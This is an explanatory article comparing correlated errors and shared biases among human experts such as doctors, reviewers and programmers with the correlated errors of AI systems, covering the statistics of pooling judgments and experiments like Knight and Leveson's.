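# Shared biases and correlated error among human professionals, compared with AI systems

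## What it means for experts' errors to be independent or shared

Correlated error among professionals is the tendency of doctors, judges, forensic examiners, auditors and other experts to get the same cases wrong, or to err in the same direction, more often than they would by chance. It matters wherever one expert checks another, because the second expert can correct the first one's mistake only by not making it too. Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn new attention to the subject, often by contrasting human experts, who supposedly make different mistakes from one another, with AI systems, which tend to make the same ones.

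Suppose a sixty-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with sudden pain in her chest and back. The inner wall of her aorta has torn, an uncommon emergency that resembles several more common conditions. Three doctors examine her, each without knowing the others' conclusions. If the first diagnoses a heart attack, the second a strained muscle and the third gallstones, all three are wrong, but anyone who compares their answers has a reason to order a scan. If all three diagnose a heart attack, nobody orders the scan because they agree, and she receives blood-thinning drugs that make a torn aorta more dangerous.

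Many professional judgments are numbers, which makes the terms easier to define. Suppose 20 of every 100 similar patients die in surgery, and three doctors each estimate the risk for one such patient. Estimates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent contain noise, the unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, but their average is right. Estimates of 5, 8 and 11 per cent vary less, but their average is 8, which is 12 points too low. Bias is an average error in one direction, and a single judge or a group can have it. When most members of a profession have the same bias, it is a shared bias.

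Pooling means combining people's separate judgments by averaging, voting or merging ranked lists. It corrects the first set of estimates, where the errors cancel, but not the second, where the doctors share a habit of underestimating. Adding thirty more doctors with that habit would make the average steadier but leave it 12 points too low.

Errors can also be correlated when they average out to zero, so correlated error is a broader idea than shared bias. Suppose all three doctors overrate the risk for thin patients and underrate it by the same amount for heavy ones. On a ward with equal numbers of each, every doctor's average error is zero, so none of them is biased across the ward as a whole. Yet all three are wrong in the same direction about each patient.

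Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of one variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, examined it among employers who rank job applicants with the same program. If the hospital gave its three doctors one diagnostic program and they all followed it, the patient would get the same answer three times, whether it was right or wrong.

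### Working separately, disagreeing and erring independently

People who call a panel of experts independent may mean that the experts worked without consulting one another, that they reached different answers, or that their errors are statistically unrelated. The benefit of pooling their judgments comes from unrelated errors. Two doctors' errors are independent when learning that one got a case wrong doesn't change the odds that the other did too.

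Experts who work separately can still make correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two doctors who have never met each miss the diagnosis in 10 of 100 patients on average. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same patient about once in 100. But suppose 80 of the patients are so easy to diagnose that neither doctor ever misses them, and each doctor separately has a 50% chance of missing each of the other 20. Each doctor still misses 10 patients on average, but they now both miss the same patient about 5 times in 100, five times as often as independence implies.

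Software engineers encountered shared errors when they tried to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same one separately. As Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that separately written programs tend to fail together when some inputs are hard for everybody. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem attributes this to training, because people taught alike go wrong in the same difficult places. The experiment shows that programmers working separately can still have shared errors, but not how often this happens among doctors or judges.

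Ghanem also argues that independence is a property of a pair of checkers and has to be measured from their errors. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 instead counts a reviewing organisation as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three criteria but license the same AI model and share its blind spots. The same reasoning applies to two hospitals with separate owners whose doctors learned from the same textbook.

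Disagreement among experts does not rule out a shared bias. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has run experiments on the consistency of its own reviewing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experiments showed roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from a different set of reviewers. But if nearly every reviewer also undervalued studies that use small datasets, those papers would suffer under any assignment of reviewers, and the disagreements over everything else would hide the bias.

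Agreement is ambiguous too, since experts agree both when they are all right and when they all share an error. In Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, Chierici, Reid and O'Callaghan warn that when a group of AI agents fails together, an observer may be unable to tell the failure from genuine confirmation. The hospital has the same difficulty with the three doctors who all diagnosed a heart attack.

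A panel can also do better than independence. Ghanem cites work by Littlewood and Miller on checkers who must use different methods, which can in principle make joint failures rarer than if their errors were independent. For example, a scan could be paired with a blood test that is reliable in exactly the cases where the scan is not.

### The claim about human and AI error

The claim at issue is that human experts err independently, so one catches what another misses, while AI systems all fail at once. It appears in its simplest form in the trade press. TeckNexus' *Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety*, an article about 67 AI models, argues that five human reviewers are more reliable than one because each has a different background and blind spot. It says that when one misses something, the others probably catch it "precisely because their errors aren't correlated".

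Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews of scientific papers. In answer to the objection that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, they distinguish "distributed" from "centralized" error. They say human biases are spread over several reviewers with different areas of expertise, so the errors "partially cancel out" when a committee combines the reviews. AI errors, they say, are correlated, because models trained on similar data are likely to share biases. Baumann and colleagues do not claim that human errors are independent. Some error may remain after the reviews are combined, and the quality of a human panel depends on how much.

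Their evidence is mainly about AI reviewers. They compared human reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, with reviews that AI agents wrote for 60 of its papers. On a measure of textual similarity, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human scores. Reviewers who were all correct would also resemble one another, so these similarities don't establish shared errors. Counting errors requires a standard of correctness, and Baumann and colleagues note that no ground truth for a paper's quality exists. They found that human scores predicted the conference's final decisions better than AI scores did, but the committee made those decisions after reading the reviews. It is plausible that human errors cancel in peer review, but nobody can check this directly.

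Forecasts can be checked against what happened, since a predicted event either occurs or does not. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus to three large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome, 0 or 1. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, taken from Mannes and colleagues (2014).

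The gap is wide, but the two figures come from different studies with different questions, and even 0.1 is above zero. Members of a forecasting crowd also need not share training as cardiologists do, so the human range may be too low for a profession. Another of Spiro's results suggests shared human bias. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the human crowd's forecasts tended to be too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence at most, because the comparison covered only five topics and the similarity disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

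The evidence for shared errors is firmer for AI systems than for human professionals. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard two models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

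Theorists often assume, as a simplification, that human experts err independently. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm's human evaluator ranks candidates independently of every other firm's, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), in summarizing their work, contrasts shared scoring rules with "noisy, independent evaluators". Even Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which finds most objections to monoculture weak, describes algorithms as replacing "idiosyncratic human judgment". Modellers may reasonably assume independence to keep the mathematics tractable, but the assumption is not evidence about how actual recruiters or doctors err.

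Whether experts make the same errors is easy to confuse with how one person's or model's errors are spread across subjects. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, write that a person's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They write that LLMs make mistakes more evenly across subjects, with no drop in confidence, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

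Judges' errors can be laid out in a table with a row for each judge, a column for each question and a mark for each error. Schneier and Sanders describe the pattern within a single row, where a person's errors cluster and an LLM's are scattered. Independence concerns whether the marks in two different rows fall in the same columns, which the pattern within each row doesn't determine. Two people who are both weak at calculus will both have errors clustered in the calculus questions, and members of one profession, having studied much the same things, may well reach the limits of their knowledge at the same point. Two LLMs could also make scattered errors on the same questions. Schneier and Sanders offer examples rather than counts, and they were describing the models of January 2025, so their account of LLM errors may not fit later systems.

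### Why institutions depend on it

Schneier and Sanders also list safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams count instruments before closing a wound, bookkeepers enter each sum twice, and appellate courts review the decisions of lower ones. Some of these safeguards work even when the people involved think alike. The instrument count compares what is on the tray with a known number, so it reveals a missing clamp whatever the surgeons believe. Appellate judges have no known answer to compare against. They re-examine the reasoning of a colleague with much the same legal education, and they can correct only the errors they do not share.

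Second opinions, peer review and double reading, in which two radiologists separately examine one scan, all rely on the second reviewer catching errors that the first missed. If each radiologist misses one cancer in ten, a pair with independent errors misses one in a hundred. If the second repeats every miss of the first, the pair still misses one in ten. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same limit for AI systems that review computer code. When the checkers are correlated, the rate at which both miss a fault approaches the rate at which one does alone. Most human pairs presumably fall between these extremes, and a second reader helps more when the pair's errors are closer to independent.

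In an opinion piece for the health news outlet STAT, Manrai and Rodman cite an estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, with about 15 diseases, many of them common, accounting for half of the serious harm. This concentration might mean that many doctors have trouble diagnosing the same diseases, or only that those diseases are frequent and dangerous. A second opinion would prevent much less of the harm in the first case than in the second.

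Wrongly assuming that experts' errors are independent also leads people to misread evidence. If three experts in court agree but all rely on the same untested method, the court may count one piece of evidence three times. A hospital that assumes doctors' errors are unrelated will overrate a second doctor when it compares that doctor with an AI system. The hospital needs to know how many of the first doctor's misses each would catch, and an AI system that makes the same errors as other AI systems might still make different errors from the first doctor.

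How often do professionals in medicine, forensic science, law and finance repeat one another's mistakes, and how do those mistakes spread? Is the sameness of AI systems just a stronger form of this overlap, or is it different in kind?

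## Measuring how far errors are shared

Researchers measure shared error in different ways depending on whether experts estimate a number, answer yes or no, or choose among several answers. Most of these measures compare each expert's answers with the correct ones, so they work only where the correct answers eventually become known.

### Averaging several estimates

Emergency doctors sometimes have to guess an unconscious patient's weight, because the doses of some drugs depend on it. Suppose five doctors guess the weights of the same few hundred patients, and nurses weigh the patients afterwards. Each doctor guesses 5 kilograms too high on average, and this average error is the bias, B. Each doctor's errors vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 kilograms. The correlation between any two doctors' errors is ρ.

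The usual summary of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. Squaring makes overestimates and underestimates both count, and makes large errors count heavily. For one doctor it equals B² + σ², which is 25 + 100 = 125. For the average of n doctors' guesses it is:

mean squared error = B² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging doesn't change the bias, so B² stays the same. The rest of the formula is the variance of the average, which is the sum of the covariances between the doctors' errors over all n² ordered pairs of doctors, divided by n². The n pairs that match a doctor with themselves contribute σ² each, and the n(n − 1) pairs of different doctors contribute ρσ² each, so the variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

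If the five doctors' errors are unrelated, averaging cuts the mean squared error from 125 to 45. At ρ = 0.2 it falls only to 61, and at ρ = 0.8 only to 109. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 11.2 kg for one doctor, and of 6.7, 7.8 and 10.4 kg for the average of five at ρ = 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

Adding doctors shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/n, so B² + ρσ² remains however many doctors guess. At ρ = 0.2, that remainder is 45. An unlimited number of such doctors would do no better than five whose errors were unrelated.

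Ueda and Nakano published a general version of the formula in 1996, in which the judges may differ in bias, spread and correlation. It replaces B, σ² and ρσ² with group averages. Machine-learning researchers use it to study groups of models, as in *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that what matters is then the bias of the group's average. A doctor who guesses 5 kilograms too high offsets one who guesses 5 too low.

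Crowds can estimate well because individual errors offset each other in this way. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) notes that the average of a panel's forecasts beats the panel's average member except in rare circumstances. It describes a weight-guessing contest at a local fair, where the median guess of nearly 800 spectators was only nine pounds above the true weight. The spectators must have had little shared bias, because collecting more guesses would not have removed it.

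### The effective number of opinions

Another way to express the loss from correlation is to ask how many fully independent judges would be worth as much as the group. The average of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the variance of the correlated group's average and solving for m gives:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler reached this result in the 1980s by calculating how uncertain a decision maker remains after consulting a group of equally correlated experts, then finding how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes this method. Five experts are worth 2.8 independent ones when their correlation, ρ, is 0.2, and 1.2 when it is 0.8.

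As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes such upper bounds as "remarkably low" in its abstract.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
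| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Survey statisticians use the same formula, because interviewing ten people from one family gives less information about a country's opinions than interviewing one person from each of ten families.

The formula also matters for choosing a panel. According to Broomell and Budescu, Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation among the group's judgments helps more than adding the most accurate expert available. For example, suppose one expert's judgments correlate at 0.6 with the truth. If a second expert is equally accurate and their judgments correlate at 0.8 with the first's, the average of the two correlates at 0.63 with the truth. If the second expert is less accurate, at 0.5, but their judgments correlate at only 0.4 with the first's, the average correlates at 0.66.

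Hogarth's correlations are between experts' judgments, whereas ρ in the formula for mean squared error is the correlation between their errors. The two can differ greatly. If patients' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, and two doctors guess them with uncorrelated errors that have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, their guesses will still correlate at 0.8, because both can tell a heavy patient from a light one. The correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 that Broomell and Budescu cite from medicine are between experts' judgments, so they don't establish that the experts' errors were as closely correlated.

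The effective number also leaves out bias. Five doctors with unrelated errors count as five opinions, but in the example, averaging their judgments reduces the mean squared error from 125 to 45, not to 25, which would be a fivefold improvement. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten AI judges by giving each of five models two styles of prompt, and calculated an effective number of about 3.5. They warn that this figure neither predicts how accurate a majority vote will be nor implies that three or four judges could replace the ten.

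### Two people missing the same case

A radiologist either finds a cancer or misses it, so there is no size of error to average. What matters to the patient is how often both of two readers miss. If each reader misses a proportion p of cancers, the proportion that both miss is:

joint miss rate = p² + φp(1 − p)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two readers' misses, counting a miss as 1 and a find as 0. If each reader misses 10 per cent, both miss the same 1 per cent at φ = 0, 3.7 per cent at φ = 0.3 and 10 per cent at φ = 1.

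The share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches depends on φ. If their misses are unrelated, the second reader finds 90 per cent of the cancers that the first missed, but at φ = 0.3 the second finds only 63 per cent. Similarly, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states that if two laboratory tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first than among patients in general.

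The formula can also be rearranged to give φ from the number of joint misses. In the earlier example, the two doctors each missed 10 of 100 patients, including about 5 whom both missed, so φ was (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.44.

The possible range of φ for two people depends on how often each of them errs, so values from different pairs should be compared with care. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes this limit for medical tests. Suppose one reader misses 10 per cent of cancers and another misses those same cancers plus a further 10 per cent. The second reader catches no cancer that the first missed, yet φ is only 0.67, because the second reader's extra misses lower the correlation.

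Some researchers instead report how many times more often two judges err together than they would if their errors were independent. This ratio depends heavily on how rare errors are. At φ = 0.3, two readers who each miss 10 per cent of cancers both miss the same cancer 3.7 times as often as independent readers would. For two readers who each miss 1 per cent, the ratio is about 31. The second pair has the higher ratio, but only 0.3 per cent of cancers are missed by both readers, compared with 3.7 per cent for the first pair.

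The same formula applies to false alarms but has the opposite consequence, because readers who share false alarms cause fewer unnecessary recalls between them. If each reader wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy patients, and the hospital recalls anyone whom either reader flags, it recalls 19 per cent of healthy patients when the false alarms are unrelated and 16.3 per cent when φ is 0.3. A hospital therefore needs to measure φ separately among patients with and without the disease.

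### Majority votes

Larger panels often decide by majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that if voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If nine judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a case, and their votes are independent, the majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time. The effect reverses when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. With a 60 per cent chance of error each, the majority will be wrong about 73 per cent of the time, so one judge would be more reliable than nine.

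The difficulty of a case is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the profession gets it wrong. Majority voting makes a correct answer more likely when the difficulty is below one half and less likely when it is above. A profession can have good average accuracy and still face many cases that most of its members get wrong.

Suppose that each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right in 80 of every 100 cases, but only a 40 per cent chance in the other 20, where the evidence is misleading. One judge gets 56 of the 100 right on average. A majority of nine gets about 64, even though it does worse than a single judge on the misleading cases. A panel of thousands gets about 80, because it decides almost all the misleading cases wrongly and almost all the others correctly. Someone who knew only the judges' average accuracy of 56 per cent, and assumed that they voted independently,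 would expect so large a panel to get nearly all 100 right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that covers such mixtures. Under its assumptions, larger groups are more reliable, but only up to a limit set by how often the facts available to everyone support the correct answer. The entry rejects the idea that a huge group is infallible.

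Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The annotators' most common answer may sometimes have been wrong, so the exact figure is uncertain, but such mistakes would have to be very common to explain a gap that large.

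### What each measure leaves out

Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each judge's average error, which removes any constant bias. If all five emergency doctors guess 5 kilograms too high on average, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, ρ is 0 despite this shared bias. The same happens with yes-or-no answers. If nine judges each have a 60 per cent chance of error on each case in a study, and nothing else connects their votes, φ would be 0 and they would count as nine independent opinions, but their majority would be wrong most of the time.

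Whether a shared error appears as bias or as correlation can depend on which cases a researcher studies. Suppose doctors all tend to guess 5 kilograms too high for light patients and 5 kilograms too low for heavy ones. A study with equal numbers of each finds no overall bias and a positive error correlation, while a study of light patients alone finds a bias of 5 kilograms and no correlation from this error. The sum B² + ρσ², the part of the error that averaging the doctors' guesses cannot remove, is 25 in both studies. A researcher who reports both B and ρ therefore avoids mistaking a difference between samples for a difference between doctors.

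An average correlation can also hide a cluster of judges who make the same errors. Suppose nine judges each err on 10 per cent of cases, and five of them, who trained together, always err on the same ones while the other four err independently. The average correlation over all 36 pairs is 0.28. The five form a majority, so the panel errs on 10 per cent of cases, as often as a single judge. If the same average correlation were spread evenly over all the pairs, the panel would err on only about 5 per cent, according to the beta-binomial model, a common statistical model in which difficulty varies from case to case. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that when errors among AI judges became concentrated within a subgroup, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

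Agreement statistics are easier to obtain because they require no knowledge of the truth. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which medical researchers often use to compare two people's diagnoses. It takes the rate at which they agree, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Two radiologists who agree on 90 per cent of scans have a kappa of 0.8 if each calls half the scans abnormal, but 0.44 if each calls a tenth of them abnormal. Kohli prefers φ between errors because kappa mixes how common a condition is with how closely the judges' answers depend on each other.

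More seriously, kappa, like any measure of agreement, cannot separate shared error from shared knowledge. More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem. Two yes-or-no tests on a group of patients produce four possible patterns of results, whose shares must add up to 100 per cent, so the data supply only three independent numbers. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* lists seven unknowns: how common the disease is, each test's rates of correct results among the sick and the healthy, and how far the two tests' errors overlap in each group. Researchers without a reliable standard of truth therefore need outside information about at least four of these.

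*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed expert judgments of quantities whose true values later became available, and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. In the same analysis, the experts' errors were modestly dependent when measured by how close their central estimates came to the true values, and much less dependent when measured by whether their 90 per cent ranges contained those values.

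Agreement when both err is how often two judges give the same wrong answer on cases they both get wrong. It is useful only when the correct answers are known and there is more than one way to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the figure is always 100 per cent. On a question with four options, two people who pick at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time, so only agreement above that level suggests a shared mistake.

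This measure also leaves out how often joint errors occur, so it is most useful alongside the joint miss rate. Suppose two doctors see the same patients, both misdiagnose the same 3.7 per cent of them, and give the same wrong diagnosis in 60 per cent of those cases. About 2.2 per cent of all patients then receive two matching wrong diagnoses. Another 1.5 per cent receive two different wrong diagnoses, and the disagreement gives somebody a reason to re-examine the case.

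## Why people who work separately make the same mistakes

Hard cases alone can make separate experts' errors overlap, as they did for the two doctors who each missed 10 patients in 100. Engineers who hoped to make software more reliable by combining separately written programs needed to know how much this overlap would reduce the gain. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out an answer for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and it applies equally well to doctors.

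### Cases of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers, any of whom might have written the program. For each input, they defined θ (theta) as the proportion of those programmers whose programs would fail on it. For doctors, the equivalent of θ is the difficulty of a case.

Suppose two doctors separately examine a patient whose case has difficulty θ. Neither doctor's answer affects the other's, so both are wrong with probability θ². Over many patients, the rate at which both are wrong is the average of θ². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which leads to the result as Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write it:

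probability that both err = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ²] is the average of θ² over all cases, and p is the average difficulty, which is also the average doctor's error rate. If the doctors' errors were independent, only the p² term would remain. Var(θ), the variance in difficulty, is zero only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose doctors are wrong about 2 per cent of nine-tenths of their patients and 50 per cent of the remaining, more difficult tenth. Their average error rate is 6.8 per cent. If their errors were independent, two doctors would both be wrong about 0.46 per cent of patients. Instead, both are wrong about 2.5 per cent, more than five times as many, because nearly three-quarters of each doctor's errors fall in the difficult tenth, where a colleague has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong too. A second doctor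 therefore catches 63 per cent of the first one's errors, rather than the 93 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

As with the weight guesses, the correlation depends on which cases a researcher includes. Among the difficult patients alone, each doctor is wrong half the time and both are wrong on 25 per cent, as expected if their errors were independent.

Errors can be correlated even when they are rare. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on only 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, but each of the hardest inputs makes a tenth of the programs fail. They calculated that a majority vote among five such programs would make failures about a hundred times rarer, compared with more than a hundred thousand times if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one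 in a billion would take seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

Difficulty depends on who is judging as well as on the case. Popov and Littlewood describe how Littlewood and Miller extended the model to judges who use different methods. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose a scan is wrong half the time for a tenth of patients, a blood test is wrong half the time for a different tenth, and each test is wrong 2 per cent of the time for all its other patients. Both tests are then wrong for about 0.23 per cent of patients, half the rate expected if their errors were independent.

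The formula holds no matter why a case is difficult, whether because of missing evidence, a gap in everyone's education or a habit of thought. Measuring the variance of θ therefore shows how much error is shared, but not why.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The 27 programmers were students in graduate and final-year undergraduate classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 randomly generated tests.

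Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 per cent. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code.

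Having the same teachers cannot easily explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson first identified, because all of them involved programs from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave "surprisingly similar" answers. Four made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, and ruled out ambiguity in the instructions.

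Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The four programs that compared cosines shared a fault, but it made them fail together on only eight inputs. In other cases, programs failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated.

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who championed the use of multiple programs, repeatedly criticized the experiment, as did some of his former students. They argued that the programming was casual, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates, and that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing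 whether failures coincided. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) later reported that these programs did not fail independently either. Knight was a coauthor, so the study was not a fully separate check, but so was John Kelly, one of the critics.

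The objection that the experiment used students is harder to dismiss, although the UCLA experiments used them too. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results, but saw no obvious reason why their failures would coincide less often. They suggested that students' errors might even be more random. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a student who had none. But this is one case, and the experiment provides little evidence about how often experienced engineers fail together.

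Combining the programs still reduced failures. In the reply, Knight and Leveson report that groups of three programs deciding by majority had an average failure rate of about 40 per million, compared with about 700 per million for one program. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the groups' rate would have been about 1 per million if the programs had failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs themselves, in place of the students. The 48 accepted programs came from five tools and used three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle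 of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

The ratio of observed to expected failures was lower for the agents than for the students, but this does not mean that the agents' errors were less alike, because the ratio depends heavily on how often each program fails. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs written in different languages. In 146 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs. No two of the students' faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs, since no two failed the same number of times. Majority voting among three programs cut the agents' average failures from 387 to 131 per million, a much smaller proportional reduction than for the students' programs.

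### Different clues that point the same way

People who judge a case rely on cues, which are pieces of evidence such as a symptom, a test result or a credit history. Different cues are often correlated, so two experts who use different ones can still make the same mistakes.

Broomell and Budescu modelled the correlation between two judges' judgments using five parameters. Two describe the environment: the number of cues and how closely the cues correlate with one another. The other three describe the judges: how far they differentiate between cues, how much weight they give each one, and how reliable they are. Broomell and Budescu identify the correlation between cues as central.

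A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two doctors each rate how ill a patient is by adding up the results of five tests, with no test in common. If the tests are unrelated, so are the doctors' ratings. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the ratings correlate at 0.83, because adding up several tests cancels much of the variation specific to each one and keeps what they share.

How experts weigh the evidence also matters less when the cues are correlated. Suppose two doctors use the same two tests, but one gives the first test three times the weight of the second and the other does the reverse. Their ratings correlate at 0.6 if the tests are unrelated and at 0.95 if the tests correlate at 0.8. Doctors with opposite opinions about which test matters more can therefore reach nearly the same conclusions. Inconsistency reduces agreement, because a doctor who weighs the same results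 differently from one day to the next adds noise that a colleague does not share.

Correlated judgments are useful when the cues are right, but they become correlated errors when several cues are misleading in the same way. A torn aorta, for example, can block an artery that feeds the heart and produce both an abnormal heart tracing and a blood test that indicates heart damage. A doctor who relies on the tracing and another who relies on the blood test may then both diagnose a heart attack and miss the tear, even though they used different evidence.

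Broomell and Budescu tested their model's predictions against empirical data, and also showed that adding judges typically improves results faster than adding cues. One likely reason is that another judge helps average out individual inconsistency, while another cue mostly repeats information already available. But a third doctor helps little when all the available tests point to the wrong diagnosis.

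### Habits of mind

Experts can also make the same mistakes when the evidence is not misleading. In the Draw-a-Person test, a psychologist asks someone to draw a human figure and looks for signs of personality or mental illness in the drawing. Schaeffer (1964), in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, noted that studies of specific claims about the test had usually failed to support them, yet clinicians preferred it to every other test except the Rorschach inkblots.

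In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians who used a drawing test which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. They then showed students who had never used the test a set of drawings labelled with symptoms, with the labels arranged so that no real connection existed. The students reported many of the same links as the clinicians, such as one between suspiciousness and unusual eyes. The clinicians agreed because they shared associations that seem natural to almost anyone. Each could sincerely have claimed to have confirmed the link in years of separate practice, but a hospital that asked several of them would have heard the same false answer each time.

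Anchoring is the tendency to settle on an early piece of information and adjust too little to what comes later. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for it in 108,019 emergency visits to hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients were short of breath and had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Their breathlessness could mean that the heart failure was getting worse or that they had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A triage nurse records the reason for each visit before the doctor sees the patient, and 4.1 per cent of these notes mentioned heart failure.

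Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for differences in the patients' age and medical history. Doctors tested 8.8 per cent of patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure, and 13.4 per cent when it did not. When they tested patients with such a note, they did so about 15 minutes later than for other patients. Yet the share of patients diagnosed with an embolism within 30 days of the visit was similar, at 1.2 per cent of those with such a note and 1.1 per cent of the others. In the emergency department itself, doctors diagnosed an embolism in 0.08 per cent of patients with such a note and 0.23 per cent of the others. They therefore found about one in fifteen of the embolisms diagnosed within 30 days when the note mentioned heart failure, and about one in five when it did not.

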